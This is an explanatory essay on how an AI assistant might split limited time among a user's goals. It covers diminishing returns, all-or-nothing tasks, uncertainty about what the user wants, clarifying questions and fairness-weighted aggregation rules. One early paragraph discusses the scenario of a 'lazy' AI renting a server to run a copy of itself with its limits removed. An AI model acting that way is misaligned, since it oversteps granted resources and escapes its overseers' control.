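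Because the formula squares a goal's distance from its set point, it risks favoring unreachable targets. Suppose a goal with a weight of 1 is 100 units from its set point, and an hour of work closes only a tenth of a unit. That hour is still worth about 20, more than the 18 available from the flat search at 3 units short. After ten hours the gap is 99, and working on the hopeless goal is still worth more. Pihlakas recognizes the problem and calls for triage, which means giving up some goals altogether, but the formula doesn't determine which ones.

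A commenter on the post objected that a mild optimiser may build a strong one. An AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips and finds every action slightly unpleasant won't build walls around its paperclip bin itself, but it might rent a server and run a copy of its own code with the laziness removed. Pihlakas agreed that this could happen and said that homeostasis is necessary for safety but not sufficient. On Pihlakas's view, the main agent is responsible for whatever its copy does, and a well-built copy would inherit the other goals and see diminishing returns in building more walls. That reply assumes the copy keeps the limits that the lazy agent has a motive to remove. An ordinary assistant can lose these limits by accident, for instance if it tells a helper program to "get interviews" without saying that three a week is enough.

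It is also hard to tell which goals have a set point. The request "find me a job" covers both interviews per week, which plausibly have one, and salary, which doesn't. If the assistant gives salary a set point, it will treat any offer above that point as an error to correct.

Both of Pihlakas's curves bend downwards throughout, so an agent that adds them up tends to prefer middling results on every goal to extreme results on a few. Pihlakas accepts that this fails when an action can't be done halfway: "if you pursue two rabbits, you catch none".

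### Set-up and switching costs

Before an assistant can search for flats, it may have to learn the city's districts and register on the letting sites. Suppose each goal in the running example needs half an hour of such preparation, which has no value by itself, before its usual curve begins. With four hours available, the best split between the job and the flat yields 8.76, while the job search alone yields 9.02. Without preparation, splitting was better by 0.74. Concentrating becomes the better choice once preparation takes more than about 23 minutes per goal.

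When the budget reaches about 4 hours 36 minutes, the best plan includes the flat search again. The time for it jumps from zero to 1 hour 22 minutes, and the time for the job search falls by the same amount. The greedy procedure of always taking the best next step doesn't help here, because the first ten minutes on any goal add nothing. An assistant that looks only ten minutes ahead therefore sees no reason to start.

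*Modelling Sex Ratio and Numbers for Translocation in Meta-Population Management* covers a related case in ecology, dividing resources among individuals that all have the same S-shaped return curve. It explains that the key quantity is $m(x)/x$, the return per unit of resource. If the total available is no more than the amount at which this ratio peaks, everything should go to one individual. If marginal returns never start to fall, concentrating is best at any budget. In the job search with half an hour of preparation, the return per hour is 2.43 after one hour and peaks at 2.78 after about 1 hour 40 minutes.

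An assistant has to set up its work on each goal only once, but it loses time whenever it switches back to that goal. If each switch takes ten minutes, switching after every twenty minutes of work wastes a third of the time, and switching after every fifty minutes wastes a sixth. Pihlakas describes an agent that runs between food and water at every step and collects too little of both. The agent's needs only have to balance over a day, so it can ignore one of them for an hour.

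For AI agents, part of this overhead comes from rereading. An agent that handles several unrelated subtasks in one session usually sends the model the history of all of them with every call. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) replayed recorded sessions, giving each subtask only the history it depended on. This saved 8% of input tokens in the shortest tasks and 33% in the longest. Mixing goals therefore wastes a larger share of tokens as the session grows, although a developer can avoid much of this waste by keeping the histories separate.

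Alternating between projects delays results even when switching takes no time. *Time Allocation and Task Juggling* (Coviello, Ichino and Persico, 2012) gives the example of a worker with two projects that need ten days each. If the worker alternates daily, the projects are done on days 19 and 20, an average of 19.5 days. If the worker finishes one before starting the other, the first is done on day 10 and the second still on day 20, an average of 15.

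Their model extends this to a steady stream of projects, in which the worker divides attention equally among everything already open. If the worker has time to finish one project a week and opens projects at a rate of $\nu$ a week, the rate of completion $\omega$ is the smaller solution of

$\omega - \ln\omega = \nu - \ln\nu$

The worker completes 0.63 projects when opening 1.5 a week, but only 0.41 when opening two. The worker is just as busy, but more of the effort goes into projects that are still unfinished. Coviello and colleagues found that such juggling is common among Italian judges and show how it can arise when clients each lobby for their own case. An assistant's single client can produce the same effect by asking about the holiday whenever work on the job search is going well.

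### All-or-nothing tasks

Suppose the user has a tax return worth 5 that takes three hours, a visa form worth 4 that takes two, and a letter worth 3 that takes two. None is worth anything until it is complete, and the assistant has four hours.

| How the assistant chooses | What it finishes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Equal time for each | Nothing | 0 |
| Best value per hour first, without checking what fits | Visa form | 4 |
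| Most valuable first | Tax return | 5 |
| Best combination | Visa form and letter | 7 |

An even split gives each of the three tasks 1 hour 20 minutes, which isn't enough to finish any of them. Doing the tax return first leaves one hour, which is too short for either of the other tasks. The visa form has the highest value per hour, at 2, followed by the tax return, at 1.67, but the tax return takes three hours and only two remain after the visa form.

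Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, after a hiker who must choose which items to pack. If tasks were divisible, the assistant could work down the list by value per hour and finish the visa form and two thirds of the tax return, for a total value of 7.33. No all-or-nothing plan can beat that, and the values here are whole numbers, so 7 must be the best. *Approximation Algorithms for Optimization of Combinatorial Dynamical Systems* (2014) notes that a simple adjustment to the divisible solution guarantees at least half of the best value. The assistant works down the same list until it reaches a task that doesn't fit, then chooses either the tasks before it or that task alone, whichever is worth more. Together the two options are worth at least as much as the divisible plan, so the better one is worth at least half as much. Here the assistant would choose the tax return, worth 5. With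 only a few goals, it can do better by checking every combination, since three tasks have only eight.

The value of each extra hour also becomes uneven. A fifth hour adds 2, but only if the assistant drops the letter and does both the tax return and the visa form. A sixth hour adds nothing. A seventh adds 3, because there is now time for everything. An assistant that asks the user for more time should therefore ask for the amount it needs to finish a specific task.

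It's rarely certain how long a real task will take. *Mixed-Integer Linear Programming Approximations for the Stochastic Knapsack* (2025) distinguishes a static version of the problem, in which the chooser commits before learning any lengths or values, from a dynamic one. The order of the tasks didn't matter when the durations were certain, but it does if the visa form is equally likely to take two hours or three. An assistant that starts with the visa form can still finish the letter half the time, for an expected value of 5.5. If it starts with the letter, it can't finish the visa form if that takes three hours, and the expected value is 5.

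Splitting effort between goals is harmful only when the budget runs out for good or the user needs something finished by a deadline. If the assistant can pick up the tax return tomorrow where it left off, an hour on it today isn't wasted.

### An experiment with a budget spread too thin

Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, found a case of this in tuning AI agents. They kept a small language model's weights fixed and tried to improve the written instructions around it. They divided the instructions into four components: the agent's role, its strategy, its format rules, and its control rules, such as not repeating an action that has just failed. An automatic optimiser rewrote the components and tested each change by having the agent attempt simulated household tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based benchmark.

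| Trials spent on tuning | Success on 134 new tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.642 |
| 64, split equally over four components | 0.657 |
| 32, all on the control rules | 0.761 |
| 64, all on the control rules | 0.724 |

The equal split achieved almost nothing, because the optimiser needs about six trials to compare a new version with the old one and about ten more to check a version that looks better. Dividing 64 trials equally gave each of the four components 16, about enough to compare and check one new version, and no component got a change accepted. All four stayed empty, so the agent that scored 0.657 had the same instructions as the one that scored 0.642, and the difference between them is noise.

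Tuning the control rules with 32 trials produced a statistically significant gain (p = 0.0046). Using 64 trials produced a smaller gain that was not quite significant (p = 0.07). In another run with a total budget of 120 trials, tuning the control rules alone produced a nonsignificant gain of 0.052, and the equal split scored slightly below the untuned agent even though each component now had 30 trials. On a second benchmark, WebShop, where the agent buys products online, even giving all 64 trials to the control rules had no effect. The need for a minimum number of trials therefore explains the failure at 16 trials per component well, but the size of the benefit from concentrating is uncertain.

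Finding out which component to concentrate on also took effort. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a small test of each component first, but their own tests used 32 trials apiece, or 128 for all four, twice the 64 trials they were trying to divide well.

The experiment tuned one agent rather than serving a user's goals. The four components all contributed to the same success rate, so nobody lost anything when three of them got no trials. But a user's goals can also need a minimum amount of time before the work is useful. If a useful flat search takes at least an hour, an assistant that gives it twenty minutes for the sake of balance uses up that time without helping the user find a flat.

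### Goals that must advance together

Concentrating can also produce nothing. A left shoe is worth very little without the right one, so the value of a collection of shoes depends on the number of pairs:

$V = \min(L, R)$

where L and R are the numbers of left and right shoes. Economists call such goods perfect complements. If a cobbler can make one left shoe an hour but needs two hours for each right shoe, the best use of four hours is 1 hour 20 minutes on left shoes and 2 hours 40 minutes on right shoes. (This counts fractions of a pair.) Progress has to be equal, and effort therefore can't be.

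The plain sum in the running example can't represent this, because it gives each goal a value that doesn't depend on the others. The squared-deviation formula can't either, although Pihlakas uses food and drink to motivate it. Under that formula, bringing food up to its set point improves the score by the same amount whether or not there is anything to drink. An assistant that looks only one step ahead also fails. When the pairs are complete, another left or right shoe alone adds nothing, so the assistant will conclude that it has finished.

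The value of a collection of shoes depends on the number of left shoes or right shoes, whichever is smaller, because shoes are useful only in pairs. Even someone who doesn't care about balance would want pairs, so a formula that takes the minimum isn't necessarily a rule for protecting the worst-served goal.

Users often list complements, goals that are worth nothing without each other, as separate goals. Suppose the letter in the earlier example is the employer's confirmation that must accompany the visa form. The assistant should treat the letter and the form as one task that takes four hours and is worth 7. With four hours to spend, the plan stays the same. With five, the old plan was to do the tax return and the visa form, for a total of 9. That plan now yields only 5, because the form is worthless without the letter. The best choice is to do the form and the letter, for 7, with an hour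 left over.

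## Spreading effort under uncertainty

In most of the examples so far, the assistant has known what each goal is worth to the user and how quickly work on it produces results. In practice it has to guess, and it can be wrong in at least three ways. An attempt may fail, as when the user applies for a job and doesn't get it. The user may care about a different goal from the one the assistant has in mind. And returns may diminish faster or more slowly than the assistant expects. People give all three as reasons to spread effort across goals, but each justifies it under different conditions.

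### What diversification does for an investor

The theory of diversification comes from finance. *Portfolio Selection* (Markowitz, 1952) begins with an investor who wants only the highest expected return. This investor never has a reason to prefer a mixed portfolio, and Landsburg's argument for giving to one charity follows the same logic. Markowitz thought diversification was obviously sensible, so he rejected the rule of maximizing expected return alone and proposed that investors also dislike variance, the average squared distance between the actual return and the expected one.

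If an investor puts a share w of the money into one security and the rest into another, the variance of the whole is

$w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$

where $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the variances of the two securities and ρ is the correlation between them, which runs from −1 to 1. With equal variances and equal shares, this simplifies to $\sigma^2(1+\rho)/2$. Splitting the money halves the variance if the securities are uncorrelated, and does nothing if they always rise and fall together.

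The number of securities therefore matters less than how strongly they are correlated. As Markowitz observed, a portfolio of sixty railway shares is less diversified than one of the same size spread over several industries, because railways tend to do badly at the same time. Suppose any two railway shares have a correlation of 0.5 and shares in different industries have a correlation of 0.1. A portfolio of sixty railway shares then has 51% of the variance of a single share, while a portfolio of six shares, each from a different industry, has only 25%.

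Lower variance is worth a sacrifice only if value is concave in the total, meaning that each extra unit adds less value than the one before. The economists Rothschild and Stiglitz define a risk averter as a person with a concave utility function. Such a person prefers the less spread-out of two prospects with the same average. For example, if value equals the total, a certain 5 is as good as an even chance of 10 or nothing. If value is the square root of the total, the certain 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble is worth 1.58 on average.

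In the running example the values of the goals simply add up, so risk in one goal is no reason to work on another. Suppose the job search has an even chance of being worth twice as much as the formula gives and an even chance of being worth nothing. Its expected value is the same as before at every number of hours, so the best split of the four hours doesn't change. The answer could change if the user would be in serious trouble with neither a job nor a flat, because the first success would then matter more than the second. (A concave aggregation rule can also change it.)

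### Several methods for one goal

Spreading effort over several methods for the same goal can raise the expected result, because one success is usually enough. Even a user who doesn't mind risk should therefore want it.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that firms in the user's industry have stopped hiring. If they are hiring, each application has a 50% chance of success, so a single application has a 30% chance overall. A second application in the same industry raises the chance of at least one offer to 45%. A second application in an unrelated industry, where the user's chance is only 25%, raises it to 47.5%. The unrelated industry is the better second choice because an application there can succeed even if the user's own industry has stopped hiring.

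Diversifying across separate goals doesn't bring this gain. Finding a flat doesn't make up for not finding a job, so if the values of the two simply add, the correlation between the searches doesn't affect the best plan. An assistant that cites the benefits of diversification should therefore check whether it has several routes to one result or several results the user wants.

### When the assistant doesn't know which goal matters

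Suppose the user cares about only one of two goals and the assistant doesn't know which. Stuart Armstrong's 2019 post *When Goodharting is optimal* examines this case with a robot on a row of three squares. (Goodharting means pursuing a measure so hard that it stops tracking what one wanted.) Each turn, the robot can stay put or move one square. One possible reward function gives a point for every turn in the left square, and the other does the same for the right square. The robot thinks the left one is correct with probability 50.1% and can't learn more. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever.

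Armstrong argues that the robot should back the more probable reward function, even though it seems wrong to ignore the right square completely over a difference of 0.2 percentage points. He imagines an agent who cares only about the right square and must choose the robot's policy before learning the odds. The agent knows only that its reward function is equally likely to be the more probable or the less probable of the two. If the robot backs the more probable one, the agent can expect half a point per turn. If the robot shuttles between the ends, it reaches the right square only every fourth turn, so the agent gets a quarter of a point per turn. The agent should therefore choose the first policy, and so should one who cares only about the left square. The agent whose reward function turns out to be less probable objects only after learning the odds.

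This agreement depends on the turns the robot wastes in the middle. If it could jump directly between the ends, equal time in each would also give both agents half a point, and they would have no reason to object to a fair split. The user would still have a slight reason to object, because backing the likelier function is right 50.1% of the time. For an assistant with one user, expected value is a stronger argument than fairness, since no actual person loses.

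Both arguments assume linear rewards. Armstrong then changes the rewards so that after n turns in a square, the reward for another turn there falls to $1/(1+\ln n)$. Armstrong also adds a small chance that the experiment ends on each turn, because otherwise there would be no best policy. With these changes, the best policy is to keep returning to both squares unless the robot is completely certain.

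How soon the robot switches depends on the odds. Ignoring the turn lost in crossing, a robot that is 60% confident in the left square should switch after two turns, one that is 90% confident after about 3,000, and one that is 99% confident after more than $10^{42}$. So with mild diminishing returns, the less likely goal will eventually get some effort, but an assistant with four hours may run out of time long before then.

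#### A worked example

An assistant has ten hours and two possible goals to work on. The user cares about only one of them, and the odds are 60 to 40 as to which. This table gives the expected value of each plan when value rises in proportion to the hours spent on the right goal, and when it rises with the square root of those hours.

| Plan | Linear value | Square-root value |
|---|---|---|
| All ten hours on the likelier goal | 6.00 | 1.90 |
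| 6.9 hours and 3.1 hours | 5.38 | 2.28 |
| Five hours each | 5.00 | 2.24 |
| One hour asking the user, nine on the right goal | 9.00 | 3.00 |

If value rises linearly with hours spent, concentrating is the best plan that doesn't involve asking. If value rises with the square root of hours, the assistant should divide the hours in proportion to the squares of the probabilities, 36 to 16, which gives about 6.9 hours and 3.1 hours.

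A reader of Armstrong's post restated the argument using a plot of how well each possible plan would serve the first goal against how well it would serve the second. If the outer edge of the plot bulges outwards, only a strong belief justifies putting every hour into one goal. If the edge is straight or curves inwards, even a moderate belief is enough. In the linear case above, the edge is straight. With square roots, it is a quarter of a circle, and only certainty justifies putting every hour into one goal. With the logarithmic curve from the running example, the edge bulges less, and the assistant should concentrate once it is about 92% confident. Goals that have value only when finished make the edge curve inwards.

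#### Armstrong's conditions

Armstrong lists four conditions under which one shouldn't worry unduly about an AI that maximises its best estimate of what people want.

The AI should maximise the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, instead of only the most probable one. Both approaches choose the same action in the robot example, but they can differ when one action serves several possible goals. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the user wants a job in teaching, a 30% chance of publishing and a 30% chance of journalism. If a good writing sample would help equally with publishing and journalism, it has a 60% chance of being useful, compared with 40% for a lesson plan, even though teaching is the most likely goal.

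The AI should also put the reward functions on a common scale. Otherwise, it will put its effort into whichever possible goal is easy to score highly on and not too improbable. Armstrong calls rescaling a clear solution, but admits that every standard method introduces small distortions. If the true reward has diminishing returns, the AI must explicitly account for them.

Armstrong thinks the hardest condition to ensure is that the true reward function is among the candidates and the AI doesn't underrate its probability. Simple guesses tend to look more probable than complicated ones, but what people want is often complicated. The user who asked for a new job may want one near an ailing parent. However the assistant hedges between the job, the flat and the holiday, it will miss this goal because being near the parent isn't on its list.

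Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, studies this problem using a world with two good features, happiness and beauty. Its total value is their sum, and limited resources mean that their levels, x and y, must satisfy $2^x+2^y \le 20$. The best possible total is 6.64, with both at 3.32. Someone who can measure only happiness will raise it to 4.25 and let beauty fall to zero, so the total is also 4.25. That is an improvement if both features started at 2 but a loss if both started at 3. By Neth's test, finding out what else matters is worthwhile if doing so reduces total value by no more than pursuing the incomplete measure would, which here is 2.40.

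The conditions matter less when the possible goals are partly compatible. Armstrong adds a square to the robot's world that gives 0.7 points if the left reward function is correct and 0.5 if the right one is. Its expected reward is 0.60 per turn, against 0.501 for the left square, so the robot should go there even though it isn't the best square under either reward function. An assistant can look for similar compromises, such as a flat close to several of the user's likely employers.

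### Asking the user

In the worked example, asking is better than any way of dividing the hours, even though the question takes up a tenth of the budget. With square-root value, a budget of B hours and a probability p for the likelier goal, the assistant should ask if the question takes less than

$2p(1-p)B$

hours. With linear value, the limit is $(1-p)B$.

| Confidence in the likelier goal | Longest question worth asking, linear value | Longest question worth asking, square-root value |
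|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 h | 4 h 48 min |
| 80% | 2 h | 3 h 12 min |
| 95% | 30 min | 57 min |
| 99% | 6 min | 12 min |

Most questions take a minute or two, so on these figures, which count only the assistant's time, the assistant should ask even when it is nearly sure. But answering ten questions in an afternoon may burden the user more than the mistakes those questions prevent would. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes that an agent weigh the effort a question demands of the user, along with how ambiguous the request is and how bad a mistake would be.

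The value of a question also depends on the kind of uncertainty. Suppose the assistant in the running example thinks that only one of the three goals matters, with a 60% chance that it is the job, 30% the flat and 10% the holiday, and that h hours on the right goal are worth $10\ln(1+h)$. Without asking, its best split of four hours is 3, 1 and 0, with an expected value of 10.40. Both the split and its value would be the same if the user cared about all three goals in those proportions. If only one goal matters, spending ten minutes asking which one raises the expected value to 15.76. If the user cares about all three and the weights are right, asking wastes ten minutes.

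Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built REVOIR, a program that decides whether to ask the user a question or act now. It keeps a weighted list of guesses about what the user wants. For each question it might ask, it simulates the user's answers under the different guesses, updates the list, and estimates how well it could then act. It asks only if the expected result, minus a penalty for the question and the answer, is better than that of acting now.

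In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as a wish for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than a policy of always asking. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, a version that asked whatever would most reduce its uncertainty gave answers of similar quality but needed more clarifying questions. Some uncertainty doesn't affect what the assistant should do, so resolving it doesn't help. All the users in these tests were language models, so the tests didn't measure how soon a real person would lose patience.

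REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions whose benefit comes later. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that a question of little value on its own can make a valuable follow-up possible. For example, asking "Is the holiday for an occasion?" changes nothing if the answer is no, but if it is yes, the next question might reveal a fixed date.

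#### Unreliable and late answers

Users don't always know what they want, and their answers can mislead. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on assistants that remember their users' preferences, treats asking as an action with a fixed penalty and a chance of a wrong answer. If a wrong decision counts as a loss of 1, an assistant that always asks and follows the answer has an expected loss equal to the penalty plus the error rate. With odds of 60 to 40, guessing the more likely option has an expected loss of 0.4, so asking is better if the penalty and the error rate add up to less than 0.4.

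The assistant can do better by combining the user's answer with what it already believed. Suppose the answer in the ten-hour example is right nine times out of ten. Acting on the answer alone yields 2.70, while combining it with the original odds and hedging slightly yields 2.72. If the user says they prefer the goal the assistant thought less likely, the assistant should still keep about a quarter of an hour for the other one. Even with this unreliable answer, the result is much better than the 2.28 from the best hedge without one.

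Once the assistant has committed to one goal, a delay in asking is a bigger problem than a moderate error rate. If it works on the likelier goal for five hours before asking, the expected value falls from 3.00 to 2.60. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of delay on AI agents by leaving information out of their instructions and supplying it later. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of short tasks with software tools, agents that never received a missing detail about the goal succeeded at least once in three attempts on 40% of tasks. The success rate was 78% when they received the detail a tenth of the way through and 50% when they received it 30% of the way through. By 70% of the way through, the detail no longer helped.

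The pattern was weaker elsewhere. On a benchmark of code repairs, agents still succeeded 71% of the time when they were given the goal nine tenths of the way through, compared with 46% without it. On a set of office tasks, timing made no reliable difference. Each of these figures rests on a few dozen cases at most, so the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight. Gulati and colleagues also let agents decide whether to ask on the office tasks. They tested two models that are now old: GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

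An assistant can often keep working while it waits for the user to reply. If the hour in the ten-hour example is waiting time, the assistant can spend it on the more likely goal, which raises the expected value from 3.00 to 3.10. Hedging is mainly useful when the assistant can't reach the user before a deadline, or when the user doesn't know the answer either.

Sometimes it takes less effort to act and let the user object than to ask first. When simulated users could correct REVOIR's answers, it asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications overall, even counting the corrections. An assistant can send the user two sample flats before searching for more. It shouldn't pay a deposit or send a letter of resignation this way, because the correction would come too late.

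### Trying a goal to see how it goes

The user can't always tell the assistant how fast returns will diminish. They may know exactly how much they want a flat but have no idea whether the fourth hour of searching will find anything. The assistant usually has to do some of the work to find out.

Suppose the assistant thinks the flat search is equally likely to follow the usual curve, $3\ln(1+h)$, or to keep producing value at a steady 3 per hour. If it has to fix its plan in advance, it should average the two possibilities. It then gives the flat search two of its four hours, instead of the one it would give if it were sure of the usual curve. With ten hours, the flat search gets 7.4 instead of 2.9. The steady case dominates the average because it is the only one in which the later hours are worth much. A reader of Armstrong's post worried that slowly diminishing functions would dominate in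 this way if an AI averaged over all the candidate functions. Armstrong suggested rescaling them. That helps if the functions differ only in their units, but here the steady curve might be correct, and rescaling it would lose real value.

A better solution is to start work and measure the returns before deciding how to divide the remaining time. After an hour, the flat search will have produced 3 if returns are steady and 2.08 if they are not. With four hours in all, the best plan is one hour on the job and three on the flat if returns are steady, and three on the job and one on the flat if they are not. Both plans include an hour on each goal, so the assistant can do those two hours first, learn which curve is right, and then choose a plan without having lost anything. This approach has an expected value of 11.78, against 11.24 for the best fixed plan.

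Learning about a goal can take time from more valuable work. In the original four-hour example, spending ten minutes looking into the holiday lowers the total value by about 0.10. Suppose the search might uncover a sale that ends tonight and raises the holiday's weight from 1 to 6. Acting on it would add almost 3, so the search is worthwhile if the chance of finding such a sale is at least a little over 3%. If the user has already fixed the dates and the budget, the chance is probably lower, and the assistant should not spend time on the holiday.

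Trying out a goal is useful only if the result could change the plan. The assistant will also learn very little from spending ten minutes on a goal that needs half an hour of preparation. Exploring is most useful early, while there is still time to act on what the assistant learns.

### The habit of splitting evenly

Users may ask for an even split without having any of these reasons in mind. The best-known evidence comes from American retirement plans, in which employees divide their savings among funds chosen by their employer. In 2001, Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler argued that some savers follow a "1/n rule", dividing their money equally among the n funds on offer. Chicago Booth's summary of their findings, *Getting the Right Asset Allocation Mix*, reports that when one very large plan offered a stock fund and a bond fund, about half of its members put exactly half of their money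 into each.

If savers divide their money evenly among the funds they are offered, the mix of funds will determine how much risk they take. Across 170 plans, Benartzi and Thaler found that employees held 49% of their savings in stocks when stock funds made up about 37% of the options, and 64% when stock funds made up 81%. By their calculation, a rational investor would barely respond to this difference. Because employers might have chosen funds to suit their staff, Benartzi and Thaler also studied a company that changed its options twice. The share held in stocks rose when the company added stock funds, and again when it removed a bond fund.

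Huberman and Jiang (2006), in *Offering versus Choice in 401(k) Plans*, examined the records of more than half a million savers and found a weaker effect. Most people used three or four funds however many the plan offered, and fewer than 1 in 200 used them all. In plans with more than ten funds, the share of stock funds on the menu was not correlated with the share of savings that people put into stocks. Still, among new members who chose two to five funds, about a third divided their contributions roughly equally among the funds they had chosen, which Huberman and Jiang note can be rational.

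An equal split can be sensible for an assistant too. In the ten-hour example, spending five hours on each goal is worth 2.24, close to the best hedge. If the assistant had the odds backwards, the equal split would still be worth 2.24, but the hedge that had looked best would be worth only 2.11. Someone with little confidence in their estimates loses little by splitting equally between two goals with strongly diminishing returns.

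When goals are unequal, though, the result of an even split depends on how the user writes the list. Suppose the user in the running example replaces "find a new job" with "update my CV", "find vacancies" and "write applications". Dividing four hours equally among what are now five items gives the job search 2 hours 24 minutes instead of 1 hour 20 minutes. The total value rises from 8.47 to 9.69, although the user's wishes haven't changed.

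An assistant can use this to check what a user means by asking for balance. It can regroup the items and ask whether the user still wants the resulting division, or point out that equal time would take an hour and forty minutes from the job search. A user who wants the holiday planned regardless will probably say so. If the user's answer changes with the grouping, the even split was more likely a convenient default, and the assistant should propose a division based on what each goal is worth.

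## Concave aggregation: giving extra weight to badly served goals

Some users will still want to give the holiday more time than its value would justify, even after hearing that an equal split takes an hour and forty minutes from the job search. An assistant can accommodate them with a concave aggregation rule, which gives more weight to a gain on a badly served goal than to the same gain on a well served one.

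### From the plain sum to the worst-off goal

A single formula covers the whole range from ignoring balance to caring about nothing else. The economist Anthony Atkinson used it in 1970 to measure income inequality. Network engineers call it alpha-fairness, after a 2000 paper by Jeonghoon Mo and Jean Walrand on sharing a network's capacity among data flows. If $v_i$ is the value reached on goal i, the formula ranks outcomes by

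$W = \sum_i \frac{v_i^{1-\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon}$

or, when ε is 1, by $\sum_i \ln v_i$.

The parameter ε (which engineers write as α) sets how much extra weight a badly served goal gets. A small gain on a goal that stands at v counts $v^{-\varepsilon}$ times its size. If one goal stands at 1 and another at 4, equal small gains on the two count equally when ε is 0, and the rule is the plain sum. The gain on the lower goal counts twice as much when ε is 0.5, four times as much when ε is 1, and sixteen times as much when ε is 2. As ε grows without limit, the rule approaches leximin, which gives the worst-off goal absolute priority.

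At ε = 1, adding logarithms ranks outcomes exactly as multiplying the values does, so this is the product rule. In the running example, the product for the three goals is

$6\ln(1+h_1) \times 3\ln(1+h_2) \times \ln(1+h_3)$

The weights multiply to 18 however the assistant divides its time, so they don't affect which split has the highest product. Each goal gets 1.33 hours, for a total value of 8.47. The split that maximises the sum has a total value of 10.40, but its product is zero because it gives the holiday no time.

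For other values of ε, the assistant equalises

$\frac{a_i^{1-\varepsilon}}{(1+h_i)\,[\ln(1+h_i)]^{\varepsilon}}$

across the goals, which gives these divisions:

| ε | Job | Flat | Holiday | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 3 h | 1 h | 0 | 10.40 |
| 0.5 | 1 h 57 min | 1 h 21 min | 42 min | 9.58 |
| 1 (product) | 1 h 20 min | 1 h 20 min | 1 h 20 min | 8.47 |
| 2 | 48 min | 1 h 9 min | 2 h 3 min | 6.95 |
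| No limit (worst-off goal) | 16 min | 36 min | 3 h 8 min | 4.25 |

Above ε = 1, the goal the user cares about least gets the most time. The rule favours goals with low values as if they were neglected, but the holiday's value is low mainly because the holiday matters little. The assistant can avoid this by using each goal's importance as its exponent and maximising the weighted product $v_1^6 \times v_2^3 \times v_3$. This gives the job search 2 hours 13 minutes, the flat search 1 hour 17 minutes and the holiday 31 minutes, for a total of 9.88.

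#### What happens at zero

For any ε above zero, the marginal value of time on a goal grows without limit as the time spent on it approaches zero, so every goal gets some time. That time may be too short to be useful, as with the three minutes the holiday gets at ε = 0.1.

Multiplying the goals' scores has a worse problem, because if one goal stays at zero, every plan scores zero. If no flats are available, for example, a plan with a good job search scores the same as one with a wasted search. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a recommender system that avoids this with a small floor. The system chooses sets of products, live streams and videos to show a shopper, and combines predicted clicks, orders, sales value and repeat purchases in a weighted product. It first rescales each score so that the worst set in the batch gets 0 and the best gets 1, then raises anything below 0.0001 to that level.

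The size of the floor affects the ranking. Suppose the four scores have equal weights and the floor is 0.0001. A set that is worst on one measure and best on the other three scores $0.0001^{1/4}$, or 0.1, so it loses to a set that is halfway on all four and scores 0.5. With a floor of 0.1, it would score 0.56 and win. A set can get the floor score on a measure even if it is only slightly worse than the rest of its batch. *OneTrans-GSR* also warns that the product doesn't guarantee an improvement on every objective.

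*C-MORAL* (2026), which trains a language model to modify molecules, also multiplies its scores, on the grounds that the geometric mean (the n-th root of the product of n scores) approximates the minimum. The approximation is loose. For example, scores of 1 and 9 have a higher product than scores of 2 and 4 (9 versus 8) but a lower minimum (1 versus 2).

### What each rule has to compare

To add values across goals, the assistant needs to know how a gain on one compares with a gain on another. It doesn't need to know which goal has the higher value, because adding 100 to every possible value of the holiday changes no decision. Under the worst-off rule, it instead needs to know which goal has the lowest value, but not how far below the others it is.

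The product requires neither of these comparisons, but it does require a zero point for each goal. If the assistant mistakenly scores the holiday on a scale ten times too large, the holiday's share of the four hours jumps from nothing to 2 hours 41 minutes under the sum but doesn't change under the product. This makes the product attractive for an assistant that can't put a flat and a holiday on one scale, the difficulty that Smith and colleagues consider unsolved.

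But zero points are hard to find too. If the assistant does nothing, the user might still book a passable holiday alone. Counting that holiday as worth 1 instead of 0 cuts the assistant's time on it from 80 minutes to 42 under the product, but makes no difference under the sum. Apart from the sum, the product and the worst-off rule, all members of the family need both a common unit and a true zero, so they require the assistant to know the most.

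People can easily assume, without noticing, that scores for different goals share a common unit. In much current training of language models, a second model, the judge, scores each response against a checklist of criteria called a rubric, and the training program averages the scores. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that equally weighted criteria don't have equal influence, because the judge scores some more decisively than others. A criterion's influence is its weight times the gap between the judge's average scores for responses that meet it and responses that don't.

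Fan and colleagues found that rescaling every criterion so that the gaps match made the rankings worse, even though they used the correct answers, which a training program wouldn't normally have. The share of response groups in perfect order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. This is partly because the judge can often barely assess a criterion with a small gap, so widening the gap also amplifies noise. An assistant with only a vague idea of how the holiday is going should likewise hesitate to scale up that estimate to match its firmer knowledge of the job search.

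### The well-rounded life

Hurka's *The Well-Rounded Life* gives the best-developed argument for applying a concave rule to one person's goals, for goods that are worth having for their own sake. On the well-rounded ideal, the value of a unit of knowledge relative to a unit of achievement depends on how much of each the person already has, rather than being fixed. The same gain in knowledge adds less to the life of a scholar who has achieved little in practice than to the life of a busy organiser who knows little.

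Concave aggregation accounts for a common judgement about lives that go badly in one respect. Charles Darwin wrote in his autobiography that he had lost his taste for poetry and music after decades of scientific work. He called this a loss of happiness and thought it might have harmed his intellect and character. As that taste declined, it would have taken more scientific success to make up for each further loss.

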